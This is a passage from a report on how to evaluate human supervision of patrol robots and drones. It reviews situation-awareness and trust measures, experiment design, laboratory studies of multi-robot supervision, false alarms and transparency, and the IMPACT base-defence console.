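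The NIST experiments involved a single road vehicle, so they don't show that the method works for a supervisor who switches attention among eight robots. They also measured what the supervisor knew, and a guard who knows which robot is about to confront the cleaner may still press the stop button too late.

### Eyes, hearts and brains

Eye trackers and body sensors take measurements without interrupting the guard. An eye tracker can record how long a guard takes to look at a new alert and whether the guard ever looks at the video behind an "animal" label. But it measures only perception, since a guard can look straight at a crouching thief and mistake him for a fox. Moens and colleagues report that only four of ten studies comparing eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation. Glasses, workload and changing light also affect the readings.

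Heart rate responds to workload and stress as well as awareness, so a rise is hard to interpret. Brain measurements look more promising but have less evidence. Moens and colleagues found three studies of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and all three reported correlations with scores from direct questions. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has since reported EEG from 29 people and infrared measurements of brain activity from 24 as they performed a complex task or monitored automation. For now, these sensors are best used as a supplement, to show when attention lapsed during a long shift.

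### Trust in words and in behaviour

In a trust questionnaire, participants typically rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can rely on this system", often on a scale from 1 to 7. The score measures their opinion of the system rather than their reliance on it, which is whether they accept the software's label without looking, open the video to check, or override the label.

Suppose the software labels 100 figures and gets 90 right. Two supervisors both rate their trust in it at 5 out of 7, and each accepts 50 labels unchecked. The first accepts 45 of the 90 correct labels and 5 of the 10 wrong ones, which is no better than choosing at random which labels to check. The second accepts 50 correct labels and no wrong ones, perhaps because this person has learned to check when there is fog. The two have the same trust score and make the same number of checks, but only the second checks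 all of the software's mistakes.

An evaluator has to plant some wrong labels and report reliance separately for right and wrong ones. Workload has to be the same in both conditions, because a busy supervisor may accept a label for lack of time rather than because they trust it. A supervisor may also open the video and still accept a wrong label, so the log should record how many wrong labels the supervisor overrode after opening the video.

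Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a US Army report on crews with robotic combat vehicles, suggest assessing trust by analysing what team members communicate and look at, as well as what they do. They say these measures still need testing.

### Choosing people, sessions and surprises

Experimenters can have each participant use both consoles (a within-participants design) or give each console to a different group (a between-participants design). The first needs far fewer people because it compares each person with themselves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in response time, a study needs about 34 people who use both consoles, or 128 split into two groups. The figure of 34 assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two results. When participants use both consoles, half should start with each one so that practice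 doesn't favour either.

Tests of rare failures, unlike other tests, need separate groups of participants, because someone whose robot once stopped sensing its surroundings without warning will watch for it from then on. Each person also provides only one yes-or-no result, which carries little information. If 50% of one group and 80% of the other notice the failure, the study needs about 39 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 90% and 95%, it needs about 435 in each.

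Students are cheaper to recruit than guards and can show whether a label is confusing. But guards know what a fox does on a fence, and the console they use at work may lead them to expect something different from the screen. To find out how well a site will be protected, an evaluator needs to test the interface with working guards on shifts of normal length.

A simulator can present the same intrusion to every participant, which a test with a live robot cannot. Live tests include mud, glare and radio delays that programmers may have left out of the simulation. Moens and colleagues cite one review in which only 12% of the studies took place in real settings, and a finding that drivers reacted faster on real roads than in simulators. Testers can combine the two methods by measuring delays and recording video on live robots, then adding them to the simulation.

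### A test of one veto

The robot in the earlier example reaches a person 40 seconds after detecting them, with its siren on, unless the supervisor stops it. The following test is invented, but a site with enough guards could run it.

The evaluators first write down the pass mark. With two other alarms waiting, supervisors must stop the robot before it reaches a harmless person at least 90% of the time. They must also let it continue towards at least 90% of trespassers, because otherwise a supervisor could pass by stopping the robot every time.

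Engineers then test the stop command without a supervisor. They press the stop button several hundred times, with good and bad radio reception, and time how long the real robot takes to stop. The simulator uses these delays, including the longest ones.

Sixty-one working guards each complete one simulated eight-hour night. They have practised until they can stop a robot without hesitating. They know they are in a test and that something unusual may happen, but not what or when. Foxes appear and batteries run low at the depot's usual rate. At a random time after the second hour, two nuisance alarms sound, and ten seconds later a robot detects a cleaner whose name is on the access list. At another random time, a trespasser appears after the same sequence of alarms. Half the guards encounter the cleaner first, and the evaluators also analyse the first encounters separately, in case they make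 the guards more alert for the second.

The software logs when the alert appears, when the guard opens it, when the guard presses stop and when the robot comes to rest. Only the time the robot comes to rest counts towards passing. A guard who has fallen asleep counts as a failure, since guards fall asleep at real sites too. The test doesn't use SAGAT freezes, because a pause would wake people up and give them time to think. The workload questionnaire comes at the end, with a replay of the two encounters.

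The console passes if the guards fail at most twice with the cleaner and at most twice with the trespasser. If the true success rate were only 90%, a result that good would occur by chance less than 5% of the time for either type of encounter. The rule is strict enough that a console with a true success rate of 95% with the cleaner would pass that part only about four times in ten, while one with a rate of 98% would pass almost nine times in ten. Testing more guards would make a good console less likely to fail.

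If 55 guards stop the robot in time for the cleaner, the console fails. That is 90% of this group, but it is too weak a result to show that guards in general would reach 90%. The designers can use the log to find what to fix. If the other six pressed stop a few seconds late, longer-range detection would help. If they never opened the alert, the designers need to make it more noticeable. After any changes, a smaller group should repeat the encounters with a live robot and an actor.

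### Ratings, short sessions and expected intruders

Many evaluators use ratings instead. According to Green and colleagues, US operational tests measure situation awareness mostly with surveys, although survey results correlate only weakly with mission performance. People's ratings of their own awareness seem to reflect mainly confidence and workload, and most studies that compared them with direct questions found no significant correlation. Ratings are still worth collecting. They take little effort to collect, and guards who dislike a console may refuse to use it, as some did at Anniston. A supervisor's confidence is also useful to know alongside a test score, because a confident supervisor who answers wrongly is less likely to check.

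Boredom is almost impossible to study in short sessions, and SAGAT adds to the problem because guards who have to answer questions every five minutes have little chance to let their attention wander. But short sessions reveal confusing displays quickly, and few laboratories could afford to test every early design for a whole night. A sensible compromise is to compare designs in short sessions with regular freezes, then test the best one over full shifts with few interruptions. Moens and colleagues advise researchers who have to depart from the SAGAT rules to document the change and assess its effect.

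The hardest criticism to answer is that participants expect an intruder. In *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues describe the prevalence effect, in which people are more likely to miss a target the rarer it is. The main cause seems to be that people become less ready to report a target as they learn that nearly every event is harmless. The effect can be large even if skill stays the same. For example, a guard with a d′ of 2.12 might find 90% of intruders in the laboratory while reporting 20% of harmless events as intruders. If the guard reported only 1% of harmless events as intruders on an ordinary night, the same d′ would mean finding just 42% of intruders.

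A comparison between two consoles may still be valid if both groups of guards expect intruders equally, but the hit rate measured in the experiment does not carry over to the site. Making intruders rarer in the experiment helps, but at one per shift, observing 100 responses takes 100 shifts. A site could collect these responses more cheaply by inserting recorded intruders among the real alarms during guards' ordinary work, as long as the software tells the guard that each one was a test before anyone sends out a patrol.

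## Laboratory experiments on workload, attention and trust

Laboratory experiments on supervising several robots mostly use students, simulated robots and sessions of a few minutes. Experimenters make faults frequent so that each participant produces enough data to analyse. The results therefore apply more to a guard's busiest minutes than to the long, quiet periods before them.

### More robots, with and without warnings

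In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), 21 people, mostly university students, had to keep simulated robots on their planned paths. Each person supervised three robots and six robots, with and without warnings, for two and a half minutes each time. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its path. Six seconds later, it either returned by itself or stopped. Participants could step in by choosing the robot from a list and clicking a point on its path. The warning was an orange icon that marked a drifting robot in the list. Without it, participants had to spot the drift on the map.

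People corrected a drift about 2.1 seconds faster with warnings than without them when there were six robots, and 1 second faster when there were three. With warnings on, doubling the number of robots made no detectable difference to reaction time. In sessions with six robots, the median number that stopped completely was 2 without warnings and 0 with them.

Although the warnings prevented most of the stoppages, they had little effect on the scores. A robot earned 10 points for every second on its path, so six robots could earn 9,000 points in a session. Warnings raised the average score with six robots by only 172 points, or about 2% of the maximum. A site that counted only hours of completed patrol might conclude that the warnings were of little use.

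One robot drifted every 5 seconds whether there were three robots or six, so participants with six had more places to search but the same number of problems to fix. On a real site, more robots normally bring more events.

Bahodi and colleagues conclude from interviews and performance, without eye tracking, that people fixate on warnings. More than half the participants said that with warnings on, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. Some had begun by watching the robots, then realised that watching the icons was easier. Bahodi and colleagues worry that such people lose their overview of the site, which is plausible, but nobody asked the participants what they knew about the rest of the map. The warnings in this experiment also never failed, so watching only the list was a sensible way to earn points. At a depot, a supervisor with the same habit would miss a robot with a fogged lens,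 because a fogged lens triggers no warning.

Seventeen of the 21 participants said they tried to correct a drifting robot themselves instead of waiting to see whether it would recover. Yet with six robots and no warnings, the median share of drifts in which the robot recovered by itself was 18%, compared with 0% in the other three conditions. Some of these recoveries happened because participants chose not to intervene, but several people said they had been too slow.

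Participants also rated the robots as more capable when there were six, although the software was the same. Each robot failed half as often in that condition, and supervisors who responded more slowly saw more robots recover without help. One participant said that seeing robots return by themselves had increased their trust. An overloaded guard could also come to trust a patrol robot because it recovered before the guard had time to respond, which is a poor reason to trust it.

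A 22nd participant preferred to watch the robots and never intervened. Bahodi and colleagues left this person out of the analysis, which is reasonable when comparing two displays, but a site would have to include such a guard in its own evaluation.

### Who steps in, and when

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied whether experienced people are more patient. They showed 27 people (11 novices, 11 who knew some robotics and 5 who were experienced) a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels, one at a time. Everyone saw the same recorded drive and could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a point to drive to. The run stopped when they intervened, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

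The researchers had built a failure into each tunnel, such as a dead end where the robot got stuck. Novices intervened earliest, usually because the robot had stopped or come close to a wall, while the other two groups waited until nearer the planned failure. With help from these two groups, the robot explored more of the tunnels than it did alone, whereas the novices' help made no significant difference. Novices were still about as confident as experienced participants (7.0 and 6.8 out of 10), while the middle group rated itself only 4.2. These ratings came from only 19 people.

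In the third tunnel, the robot did better without any help. It drove normally until late in the run, when it chose a long stretch it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants recognised this mistake and corrected it. It would be just as hard to notice that a patrol robot was circling the wrong part of a yard, because the robot would still be moving on the screen.

The published p-values make the finding about timing look more certain than it is. The tests appear to treat the 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four, so one impatient novice would count as four separate observations. The experienced group was also very small because few people know this simulator well.

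Waiting to intervene isn't always the better policy. In a tunnel, an unnecessary order sends the robot on a detour. But at a fence, a stuck robot leaves a gap in coverage, and a guard with nothing else to do loses only a few seconds by stepping in early. Waiting is more useful when other robots also need help, but participants in this experiment supervised only one.

Most participants wanted the robot to request help so that they would not have to notice the problem themselves. This preference fits supervision by exception well, but relying on such requests would not have helped in the third tunnel, where the software had no fault to report.

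### Larger fleets and new displays

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a headset display that shows the supervisor a three-dimensional miniature of the site with the drones moving through it. Six experienced drone pilots used it to supervise simulated inspections of city buildings. Each pilot supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, spending seven minutes with each fleet. The drones flew by themselves, but pilots could reroute them or take manual control, for example after a loss of satellite positioning. These faults became more frequent as the fleet grew, unlike the drifts in Bahodi and colleagues' experiment.

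| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points covered by the whole fleet, out of 532 | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The last row multiplies the one above it by the number of drones. Xu and colleagues consider 5 to 10 drones manageable and treat their fan-out estimate of 10.6 as an upper limit, but the right limit depends on which row matters for the task. Awareness of the drones' status had already dropped sharply at 10, while the fleet covered more ground with every drone added. A building surveyor might accept less awareness in return for more coverage, but a guard who doesn't know which drone has stopped doesn't know which part of the fence is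 unwatched.

Two of the declines may be less serious than they look. With 15 drones, the fleet covered about 91% of the inspection points, so some drones may have been running out of points to inspect. The awareness test was also harder, because pilots had to count the stopped drones among 15 instead of 5. With only six pilots, the study provides at most weak evidence for any of these differences.

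The pilots' strategies changed with fleet size. One said that with few drones he could plan which buildings to finish first, but with many his priority was keeping everyone safe. Pilots with 15 drones tended to leave them alone until an alert came. The MDARS designers had aimed for this way of working, but these pilots fell back on it because they had no attention to spare.

Differences in the tasks and measures explain much of the apparent conflict between Xu and colleagues' results and the finding that doubling the robots did no harm when warnings were on. Only the drone pilots got more faults with more machines. One experiment timed reactions while the other tested what people knew, and a supervisor can react promptly to every icon but still know little about the fleet.

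Xu and colleagues did not compare their miniature with an ordinary flat map, so the experiment can't show that the third dimension helps. An early version of their design automatically centred, rotated and zoomed the view to follow the chosen drone. This was quick, but pilots complained that they lost sight of the wider mission, and the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom. The MDARS map also centred itself on the most urgent robot, so its guards may have had the same problem.

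*Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) tested a tablet display with 31 people and 20 simulated robots. The robots searched for a target by themselves but could not sense hazards, which shut down any robot that entered them. Messages on the tablet showed where the hazards were, and the participant could then mark a square as forbidden or swipe the screen to push nearby robots in one direction. Each person completed six five-minute tasks.

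At least one robot ended within 12 metres of the target in 98% of the tasks. All the surviving robots did so in only 19%. At least half of the robots survived in 94% of the tasks. (The abstract also says that more than half the robots reached the target in nearly 67% of tasks. In the detailed results, that figure is for the centre of the group, and half the robots got within 12 metres in 85%.)

These are respectable numbers, but it is hard to know how much the display contributed to them. Everyone used the same display, and because there were no runs in which the robots searched without a person, it is unclear whether they would have found the target anyway.

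The ranking of the three kinds of hazard also depends on the measure. Hazards that moved around destroyed the most robots, a median of 7 out of 20, compared with 4.5 for hazards that spread from one point and 3.5 for scattered ones. Spreading hazards left the group farthest from the target, with its centre 16.7 metres away, compared with about 6 metres for the other two. But the distance measure includes only robots that are still working, so a supervisor could improve the score by losing the robots farthest from the target.

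### Two people sharing the robots

Two guards at a site can each supervise their own robots or share all of them. Sharing came out better in the queueing calculation because both guards would rarely be busy at once, but the calculation did not include any confusion that sharing might cause.

In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel and Pinciroli (2020) had 14 pairs of students use tablets to direct eight real robots, which pushed two objects into exact positions. In one version, the first person could only tell the robots where to carry each object, and the second could only steer individual robots to nudge it into place. In the other, both people could do either job.

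With fixed roles, the first person had far less to do than the second and became easily distracted. With free roles, the work was more even, and whoever finished first usually went to help the other. Twenty-five of the 28 participants preferred free roles. The median time to finish was 7.9 minutes with free roles and 10.6 with fixed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fixing the roles also limited the controls each person could use. Patel and Pinciroli argue that this hardly mattered, because people with free roles chose the same controls for the same jobs.

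By contrast, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, describe a 2010 experiment by Lee, Wang and colleagues in which operators did better with separate sets of robots than with a shared set, where two people could give the same robot conflicting orders. The two findings probably conflict because the tasks were different. According to Patel and colleagues, the operators in 2010 did not communicate, whereas the later pairs could talk and see each other's changes on their tablets.

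Patel and colleagues then tested the effect of communication by having nine pairs direct nine real robots under four conditions: no communication, talking, seeing each other's actions on the screen, and both together. People rated the information best when they had both, and most preferred that condition. However, neither their scores nor their reported workload differed significantly between the conditions. Scores rose from one session to the next as people practised, which may have hidden a small benefit. With only nine pairs, the experiment was also too small to detect anything but a large benefit.

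When two people ordered the same robot to different places, both systems obeyed the latest command. Two students in one room can resolve such a conflict by talking, but a dispatcher and a patrol team several kilometres apart may not realise that one has cancelled the other's order to watch a gate. A guard's console would therefore need to show who gave the current order.

### False alarms and misses

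The warnings in Bahodi and colleagues' experiment were always right, but real detection software both raises false alarms and misses threats, and these two errors should affect a guard differently. Researchers use *compliance* to mean responding to an alarm, and *reliance* to mean leaving the machine unchecked while it is silent. In these experiments, "false alarm" usually means any alarm raised without a real threat, including what a site would log as a nuisance alarm.

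Suppose a depot's cameras record 1,000 movements, of which 10 are intruders. The site can choose between a sensitive setting and a strict one.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders that set off an alarm | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Harmless movements that set off an alarm | 99 of 990 | 10 of 990 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9 of 108 (8%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Intruders among the silent recordings | 1 of 892 (0.1%) | 4 of 984 (0.4%) |

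With the sensitive setting, a guard learns that most alarms are false and may respond slowly, but has little reason to check recordings that triggered no alarm. With the strict setting, the guard has good reason to respond quickly to alarms and more reason to check those recordings. If the two effects were independent, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance.

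*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested whether people's compliance with an alarm is independent of their reliance on its silence. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a system for faults with an imperfect alarm. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance, as expected. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more than misses did. Students who stopped believing the alarm apparently also stopped trusting its silence.

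In *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Chen and Barnes, 2012), participants managed a team of simulated ground robots with a software assistant that proposed new routes. The assistant was prone to either false alarms or misses, and was right either 60% or 90% of the time. The kind of error affected how well participants spotted targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. Their attention skills and experience with video games also affected how well they handled several tasks at once. These results are weaker support for a general rule that false alarms are worse than misses, and at a guarded site a miss usually does more harm.

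A guard who opens the video and sees a fox knows why the alarm sounded. Such an alarm may damage trust less than one where the video shows an empty scene, which would be another reason for a site to log the two types separately.

### Approving a label or correcting it afterwards

In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues examined how people deal with missed targets and wrong labels when software does different amounts of the work. In their experiment, 41 people each supervised four simulated drones on five-minute missions. The drones photographed soldiers along several routes. Participants had to make sure each soldier was correctly labeled as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose a route without enemies for a convoy.

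Each participant worked under four conditions. In the manual condition, the software found the soldiers and the participant labelled them. In the advice condition, the software also suggested a label, which the participant had to enter. In the consent condition, the software filled in the label and waited for the participant to confirm it, so the participant was in the loop. In the veto condition, the software filled in and confirmed the label, and the participant could change it afterwards, which is a lenient form of on-the-loop supervision.

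| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
| People who chose a wrong route, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto were significantly better than the other two conditions on accuracy, workload and stress, and did not differ significantly from each other. A site manager could read this as a reason to choose veto, which frees the guard for other things.

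The errors are a reason for more caution. In each mission, the software missed 2 of 26 soldiers and mislabelled 2 of the 24 it found. In the veto condition, it would have got 22 of 26 (84.6%) right without human intervention. With a person supervising, 88.5% were right, or about 23 of 26. If participants introduced no mistakes of their own, they corrected only about one of the software's four errors on average.

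Participants left more wrong labels uncorrected under veto than in either of the other two conditions where the software supplied labels. They also found fewer of the missed soldiers than in any other condition, including the manual one, where they had more work to do. Many had said that veto gave them extra time to watch the drones. Rebensky and colleagues suspect over-trust, which is reasonable, but they report no significance tests for these two comparisons.

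These results may explain why the two older simulations that Chen and colleagues describe produced conflicting results on whether asking for a person's consent works better than giving them a veto. When software is right about 92% of the time, total accuracy depends mostly on the software, so accuracy can look the same under both arrangements even if people catch fewer mistakes under one of them.

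The trust questionnaire showed no significant difference between the four conditions. Rebensky and colleagues also counted how often people took their own photographs, as a sign of distrust in the drones, and found that this happened most in the advice condition. But the count partly measures free time, because busy people take fewer photographs however little they trust the software. The analysis excluded six people whose trust ratings or photograph counts were unusually high or low. Removing outliers is common, but these may be some of the most informative participants in a study of over-trust and under-trust.

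A guard's veto would usually be harder to use than the one in this experiment. Participants could correct a label at any point in the mission, but a guard would have to overrule the robot before it confronted the cleaner.

### Whether explanations help

In the advice condition, the software only suggested a label for each soldier. Participants found this hardly less work than labelling without help and rated it the least effective of the four conditions. Some wondered why the software had chosen a label and then doubted their own judgement. The wording may have contributed, since the advice messages used "thinks" for a drone's identification of a soldier as an enemy, while the consent messages used "marked".

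One remedy is to show more of the reasoning. Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and colleagues proposed a model called situation-awareness-based agent transparency, where "agent" means the software that makes the recommendation. It has three levels, which follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. At the depot, a console could apply them like this:

- Level 1 shows the current plan: "Sending robot 2 to the north fence."
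- Level 2 adds the reason: "It is closer than robot 1, and its thermal camera is working."
- Level 3 adds the expected result and its uncertainty: "Arrival in 90 seconds, or up to three minutes if the path is muddy."

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, choosing between the software's first and second recommended plans for each mission. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, and the level of transparency varied between blocks. The first plan was wrong in three of every eight missions, so a participant who always accepted it would have been right only 62.5% of the time.

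With more transparency, people were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. Their trust also rose, but their response time and workload did not. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which transparency improved performance but increased response time and workload.

The software erred because it lacked outside information that the participant had, such as the commander's intent. In such cases, an explanation lets a person see which fact the software has overlooked. A guard with a delivery list is in a similar position when the software labels a driver who arrives early as an intruder. Explanations may help much less when the software misreads an image, because the stated reason would be wrong in the same way as the label.

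Studies disagree more about trust than about performance. Rebensky and colleagues cite an experiment with self-driving cars in which explanations did not raise trust ratings. This result need not contradict Mercado and colleagues, since the tasks were very different. Higher trust is also a doubtful goal, because a guard who reads "thermal camera blurred by fog" ought to trust the next label less.

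Even an explanation that takes little effort to read can take too long during a perimeter alarm. In the earlier example of the cleaner, the supervisor's veto arrived 9 seconds before the deadline on a quiet night, so ten extra seconds of reading would have made it late. The site could keep the first line of an alert very short and give the reasons only when an alarm has no deadline, or in the review afterwards.

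### Thirty faults in two and a half minutes

Participants in Bahodi and colleagues' experiment dealt with about 30 drifting robots in each 150-second session. In the earlier queueing example, a guard with eight robots gets 16 events in an eight-hour shift, so each session contained nearly two shifts' worth of events.

| Experiment | People analysed | Machines | Length of one session |
|---|---|---|---|
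| Bahodi and colleagues | 21 | 3 or 6 simulated robots | 2.5 minutes |
| Rebensky and colleagues | 41 | 4 simulated drones | 5 minutes |
| Jiang and colleagues | 27 | 1 simulated robot | Until the person stepped in |
| Xu and colleagues | 6 | 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones | 7 minutes |
| Patel and Pinciroli | 28, in pairs | 8 real robots | Until the pair finished |
| Patel and colleagues | 18, in pairs | 9 real robots | Up to 8 minutes |
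| Wattearachchi and colleagues | 31 | 20 simulated robots | 5 minutes |

This pace is realistic for some moments. If a gust of wind sets off all eight robots at once, the guard has much the same problem as a participant, and a display that helped one would probably help the other. Guards know their site and would use a display for months, so the ranking of two displays is more likely to carry over to their work than the exact times or percentages. Practice could also change the ranking. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, people improved noticeably within four short sessions.

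The over-trust results probably understate the problem on a quiet site. Rebensky and colleagues told participants in advance that the drones would be right about 90% of the time, and each mission contained several errors within five minutes. Participants had good reason to check and still missed most of the errors. A guard who has not been warned to expect errors may see hundreds of correct "animal" labels before the first one that is wrongly applied to a person.

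In Patel and Pinciroli's study, the underused partner got distracted within minutes despite having eight real robots to watch. This is the closest these experiments come to reproducing a guard's boredom, and a guard working alone at night has less to keep them attentive. Regular work, such as choosing patrol routes, might help, but it would have to hold the guard's interest over many nights.

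## Simulated base defence: one operator and a dozen vehicles

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's IMPACT project put one person in charge of a simulated military base for an hour at a time, with four drones, four ground vehicles and four boats. The events it was built to handle include fence alarms, suspicious boats, people rushing a gate and routine checks of buildings. Of the research on commanding mixed teams of vehicles, this comes closest to a security supervisor's job. (IMPACT is short for Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, and "UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any kind.)

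### Delegating by plays

IMPACT's operator gives orders by calling plays, which are named, ready-made team actions. The idea comes from American football, where the quarterback calls a practised play by name and every teammate knows what to do. *Warhorse* (Schutte, Williams and Daiker, 2017) describes how Christopher Miller's Playbook method applies this idea to drones. Someone who knows little about flying them can order a building watched, and the software works out the details.

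A quarterback sometimes abandons the play after spotting an unmarked teammate, so Schutte and colleagues want supervisors to be able to change a play while it runs or take direct control of one vehicle. At a depot, a guard might start a search of the north yard, then steer the drone to a hole in the fence that the search pattern would reach last.

Raja Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested this kind of flexibility in 2005 with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, steering robots to points on the map, or both. In the first of three experiments, plays led to more wins and shorter games when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did best when they could mix plays with manual steering, though their workload rose slightly.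 In the third, flexible interfaces worked better than restricted ones with four robots but not with eight, perhaps because people supervising eight robots had no time for the extra work of choosing how to give each order.

Plays are a form of adaptable automation, in which the operator decides how much to delegate, whereas in adaptive automation the software determines when to help. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making*, tested adaptive automation on 18 students and staff with some experience of air traffic control. After one, two or three bad decisions, depending on the condition, the software began to propose course changes, which took effect unless the participant rejected them within 15 seconds. This made traffic safer and more efficient than manual control, but the sooner the software stepped in, the more frustrated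 participants became and the less they accepted its help. Delegation avoids this frustration because the operator asks for the help, though an overloaded operator may not think to ask.

### What the base-defence experts contributed

The designers first asked base-defence experts and drone operators what decisions they make and what information they need, then used the answers to write the missions and design the console. For example, defenders have checklists for reacting quickly to certain events, so the designers built such steps into the console's task list. They also included random anti-terrorism measures, which are checks at varied times and places, such as filming all four sides of a building.

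The designers then followed ecological interface design, which distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised and takes little thought, so IMPACT's operator can command a vehicle by clicking on it on the map. Rule-based behaviour applies a known response to a familiar situation, so the console suggests plays that suit each type of alarm. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning through an unfamiliar problem, such as two emergencies that need the same drone, and a display that compares several possible plans is meant to help with this.

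### One alarm from start to finish

Frost, Calhoun and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration Interface Supporting Human-Autonomy Teaming for Unmanned Vehicle Management*, use the example of an alarm at Building 8.

1. **Alert.** A chat message reports the alarm. A software agent that monitors the chat recognises the event and adds an alarm icon to the operator's task list.
2. **Play and place.** The operator clicks the icon and sees two subtasks: send a ground vehicle to the alarm, and search the area around the building. Beside each is a button for a suitable play. The operator can also start from the map by right-clicking a place or a vehicle, which opens a menu of only the plays that fit it.
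3. **Vehicle and route.** The software recommends a vehicle by comparing travel time, fuel use and other factors. A route planner finds a fast route that avoids closed areas.
4. **Comparison.** The display can show the advantages and drawbacks of several plans. One vehicle might arrive two minutes sooner, for instance, but use much more fuel.
5. **Decision.** The operator accepts the plan by clicking a tick, or edits it first. Editing is useful when the operator knows something that the software doesn't, such as that fog has reduced visibility.
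6. **Monitoring.** The vehicle leaves its patrol and the route on the map changes from a dashed line to a solid one. The software warns the operator if the vehicle is going to arrive late, and the operator can still change the play.
7. **End.** Once the work is finished, the operator removes the task from the list, and the console keeps a record of it in a separate log.

A play starts only when the operator clicks the tick, so the operator is in the loop for that step. After that, the software drives the vehicles and the operator is on the loop.

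The steps leave out interpreting the video. IMPACT's operator can see the vehicles' video, but a separate sensor operator interprets it and reports what it shows by chat or radio. The IMPACT operator decides where to send a camera, and the sensor operator judges whether a figure in the video is an intruder. A guard working alone would have to do both jobs. Counting the sensor operator, the ratio is one person to six vehicles rather than one to twelve.

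### The task manager

The task list, called the Task Manager, has four rows in order of priority. The top row is for active threats, such as a perimeter breach or an explosive device. The second is for ordinary defence tasks, including building and fence alarms, the third is for the random anti-terrorism measures, and the last is for questions from colleagues.

A climber who sets off the fence sensor is listed in the second row as a fence alarm, and moves to the top row as a perimeter breach only after somebody has assessed the alarm. Until then, an operator who always clears the top row first might deal with a crowd at the gate before checking the climber's alarm. The fixed order therefore works well for confirmed threats but less well for alarms that a guard still has to check.

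The outline around each icon shows whether the task belongs to the operator, the software agent or both. The operator can hand a whole task or a single subtask to the agent by clicking a lightning-bolt symbol. The agent then carries it out, and the operator moves from in the loop to on the loop for that work.

In the design Frost, Calhoun and colleagues describe, the task list shades a subtask's row to mark it complete as soon as the operator calls the play, even though the vehicle may still be several minutes away. A separate display tracks the play's progress, but an operator who glances only at the task list could believe a vehicle has already searched the area. A third state, for work that has started but not finished, would prevent this.

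The agent can also misread the chat. The task manager's developers expected this and argued that the operator could compare the list with the chat window. The operator should notice a task the agent has added by mistake, because its icon will make no sense. A message the agent fails to recognise is harder to notice because no icon appears, and an operator who has learned to work from the list has little reason to reread the chat.

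### Who took part

| Evaluation | People | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 7, of whom 6 finished | Six vehicles, 13 plays, one 20-minute mission |
| Main evaluation | 8 | Twelve vehicles, 25 plays, two one-hour missions with IMPACT and two with a baseline console |
| Team study | 24 | Operator with a human or software teammate, each with their own vehicles |
| Vehicle-transfer test, 2024 | 11 | Teams with too few vehicles, which they could request from one another |

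The main evaluation is the only one of the four that compared IMPACT with another console. The baseline console represented the state of the art at the time and had no plays or spoken commands. After a full day of training, each of the eight participants completed one easier and one harder mission on each console, with the order of the consoles balanced across participants. A doctoral dissertation covers the same experiment, so its favourable results are not independent confirmation.

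### Speed and accuracy

In the main evaluation, operators did better with IMPACT on several measures of mission performance and started plays with significantly fewer mouse clicks. The mission results are the stronger evidence, because a play replaces several commands with one, which almost guarantees fewer clicks. The reduction would be just as large if the operator chose the wrong play.

Operators called 388 plays in 16 hours with IMPACT, about one every two and a half minutes. In the earlier queueing example, a guard with eight robots had an event every half hour. The test therefore covered sustained busy periods, for much longer than most laboratory experiments, but it provides little evidence about the quiet hours between them. Spending 45 seconds assessing a video clip for each play would have added 18 minutes of work to every hour.

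Operators could call a play by mouse, touch or voice. In the first trial, nobody completed a play by touch, partly because the screen often failed to register a finger. The average times for correct calls by voice and by mouse differed by only 2.5 seconds. In the main evaluation, operators called 385 of the 388 plays with the mouse and the other three by voice.

Two of the people who spoke their orders forgot to confirm them. They went on to call other plays while the spoken ones waited on the screen, and the average time to complete a spoken call rose to more than 14 minutes. This shows how an in-the-loop arrangement can fail when the operator believes a vehicle is on its way but it is still waiting for approval. A console could reduce the danger by sounding a reminder when a plan has gone unconfirmed for, say, 20 seconds.

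### Workload, usability and trust

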